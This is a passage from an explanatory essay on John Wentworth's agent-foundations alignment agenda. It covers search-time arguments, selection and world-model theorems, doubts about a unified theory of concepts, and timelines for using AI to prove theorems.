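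The commenter expects the search time to grow exponentially with the number of parts that must fall into place together, roughly as e^(cn) for n parts. Suppose c is 0.1 and a solution has 1,000 parts. If the solution is useless until all the parts are in place, the search takes e^100 steps, or about 10^43. If every group of 50 parts already improves performance, each group takes e^5 steps, or about 150, and all twenty groups take about 3,000. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but there are known cases where a solution is useless until it is complete. For example, a bridge might be open exactly when an odd number of ten particular switches are on, while the robot sees hundreds of randomly set switches. Knowing nine of the ten gives the robot no better than an even chance of predicting whether the bridge is open, so learning them one at a time earns no reward.

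This also weakens Wentworth's argument from broad optima. The commenter thinks the time it takes to find a good region depends mostly on how wide the routes into it are, not just on how wide the region is.

One reply is to start from measured performance, as Nayebi does, and give up on predicting what training will produce. Another is to prove theorems about the learning process. In a comment on the first post, Linda Linsefors described a paper that does this, which she wrote with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. It studies simple learning algorithms designed for problems in which only the chosen action matters, but in environments where the probabilities of choosing each action matter too. For example, thieves might learn how often a robot takes each route and wait on the usual one. Wentworth called the result "definitely a selection theorem". It shows that theorems about learning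 rules are possible, though these algorithms are far simpler than a large network.

### Convenient assumptions

DragonGod also worried that researchers would prove theorems whose assumptions are too strong for real systems, so the results would apply only to systems that don't matter. Wentworth thought this had already happened with coherence theorems.

The theorems about world models have improved in this respect, since Nayebi makes weaker assumptions than Richens and colleagues did. But the agent still has to do well on average over an artificial set of goals, which nobody would choose for training a delivery robot, for example. The set contains one goal for every combination of starting state, action, next state and threshold. With 20 states, 5 actions and 50 attempts per goal, which gives 51 thresholds, that is 20 × 5 × 20 × 51, or 102,000 goals.

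### One theory or thousands

Nayebi's paper has come closest to the unification Wentworth hoped for, because a single inequality about wrong bets underlies all its main results. But those results all concern what information an agent has, so they don't yet unify anything about its parts.

Some readers doubt that a unified theory of concepts exists. One commenter on the 2025 update accused Wentworth and Lorell of jumping from a few examples to a very general theory, and of treating a particular tree and the category "tree" as the same kind of thing. Another guessed that existing research contains at least 10,000 equally valuable contributions to our understanding of concepts. On this view, there is no single formula for good concepts, just as there is none for a strong economy.

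Wentworth had answered a similar doubt in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, arguing that systems often look hopelessly complicated because people describe them in the wrong terms. As a student he had believed that evolved organisms really were that complicated, until he read a textbook by Uri Alon. Mutations can connect genes' regulators in almost any pattern, but the networks that evolve are full of structure people can understand. His other example was a gas, in which collisions magnify any observer's initial uncertainty about the molecules until only a few quantities, such as total energy, help with prediction. Both examples are good reasons to look for simple descriptions, but they don't show that one theory will cover gases, genes and the meaning of "tree".

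The second commenter also doubted that developers could use such a theory to give an AI system human values, because a mind's values are spread through it in a messy way. The reply was that people can imagine having completely different goals and plan for them not much worse than usual, so planning ability may be easy to redirect, at least for a short time. After a few hours' thought, the commenter became slightly more hopeful about well-defined research problems, but not about human values.

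### Running out of time

In *The Plan*, Wentworth said he would change strategy only if AGI were 18 to 24 months away. He compared testing alignment methods without a theory to improving gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. By 2025, a commenter who agreed that abstraction was a bottleneck thought Wentworth's progress was slow compared with his own estimates of what was needed.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that researchers will have to hand some of the work to AI if time is short. But they expect human understanding to remain the main limit, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. They plan to keep working on foundational questions until very late.

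AI systems that prove theorems could help most with questions that are already precise. One of the 2025 prize problems is whether researchers lose anything by considering only natural latents that the data almost completely determine. A proof or a counterexample would settle it, and a computer could check either.

The agent structure problem still lacks a measure of agent structure, so it isn't at that stage. Faster proofs would make it easier to try out candidate measures and discard those that lead to false or trivial theorems. Researchers would still have to check the remaining measures against real networks, to see whether the systems that score high are the ones that plan.
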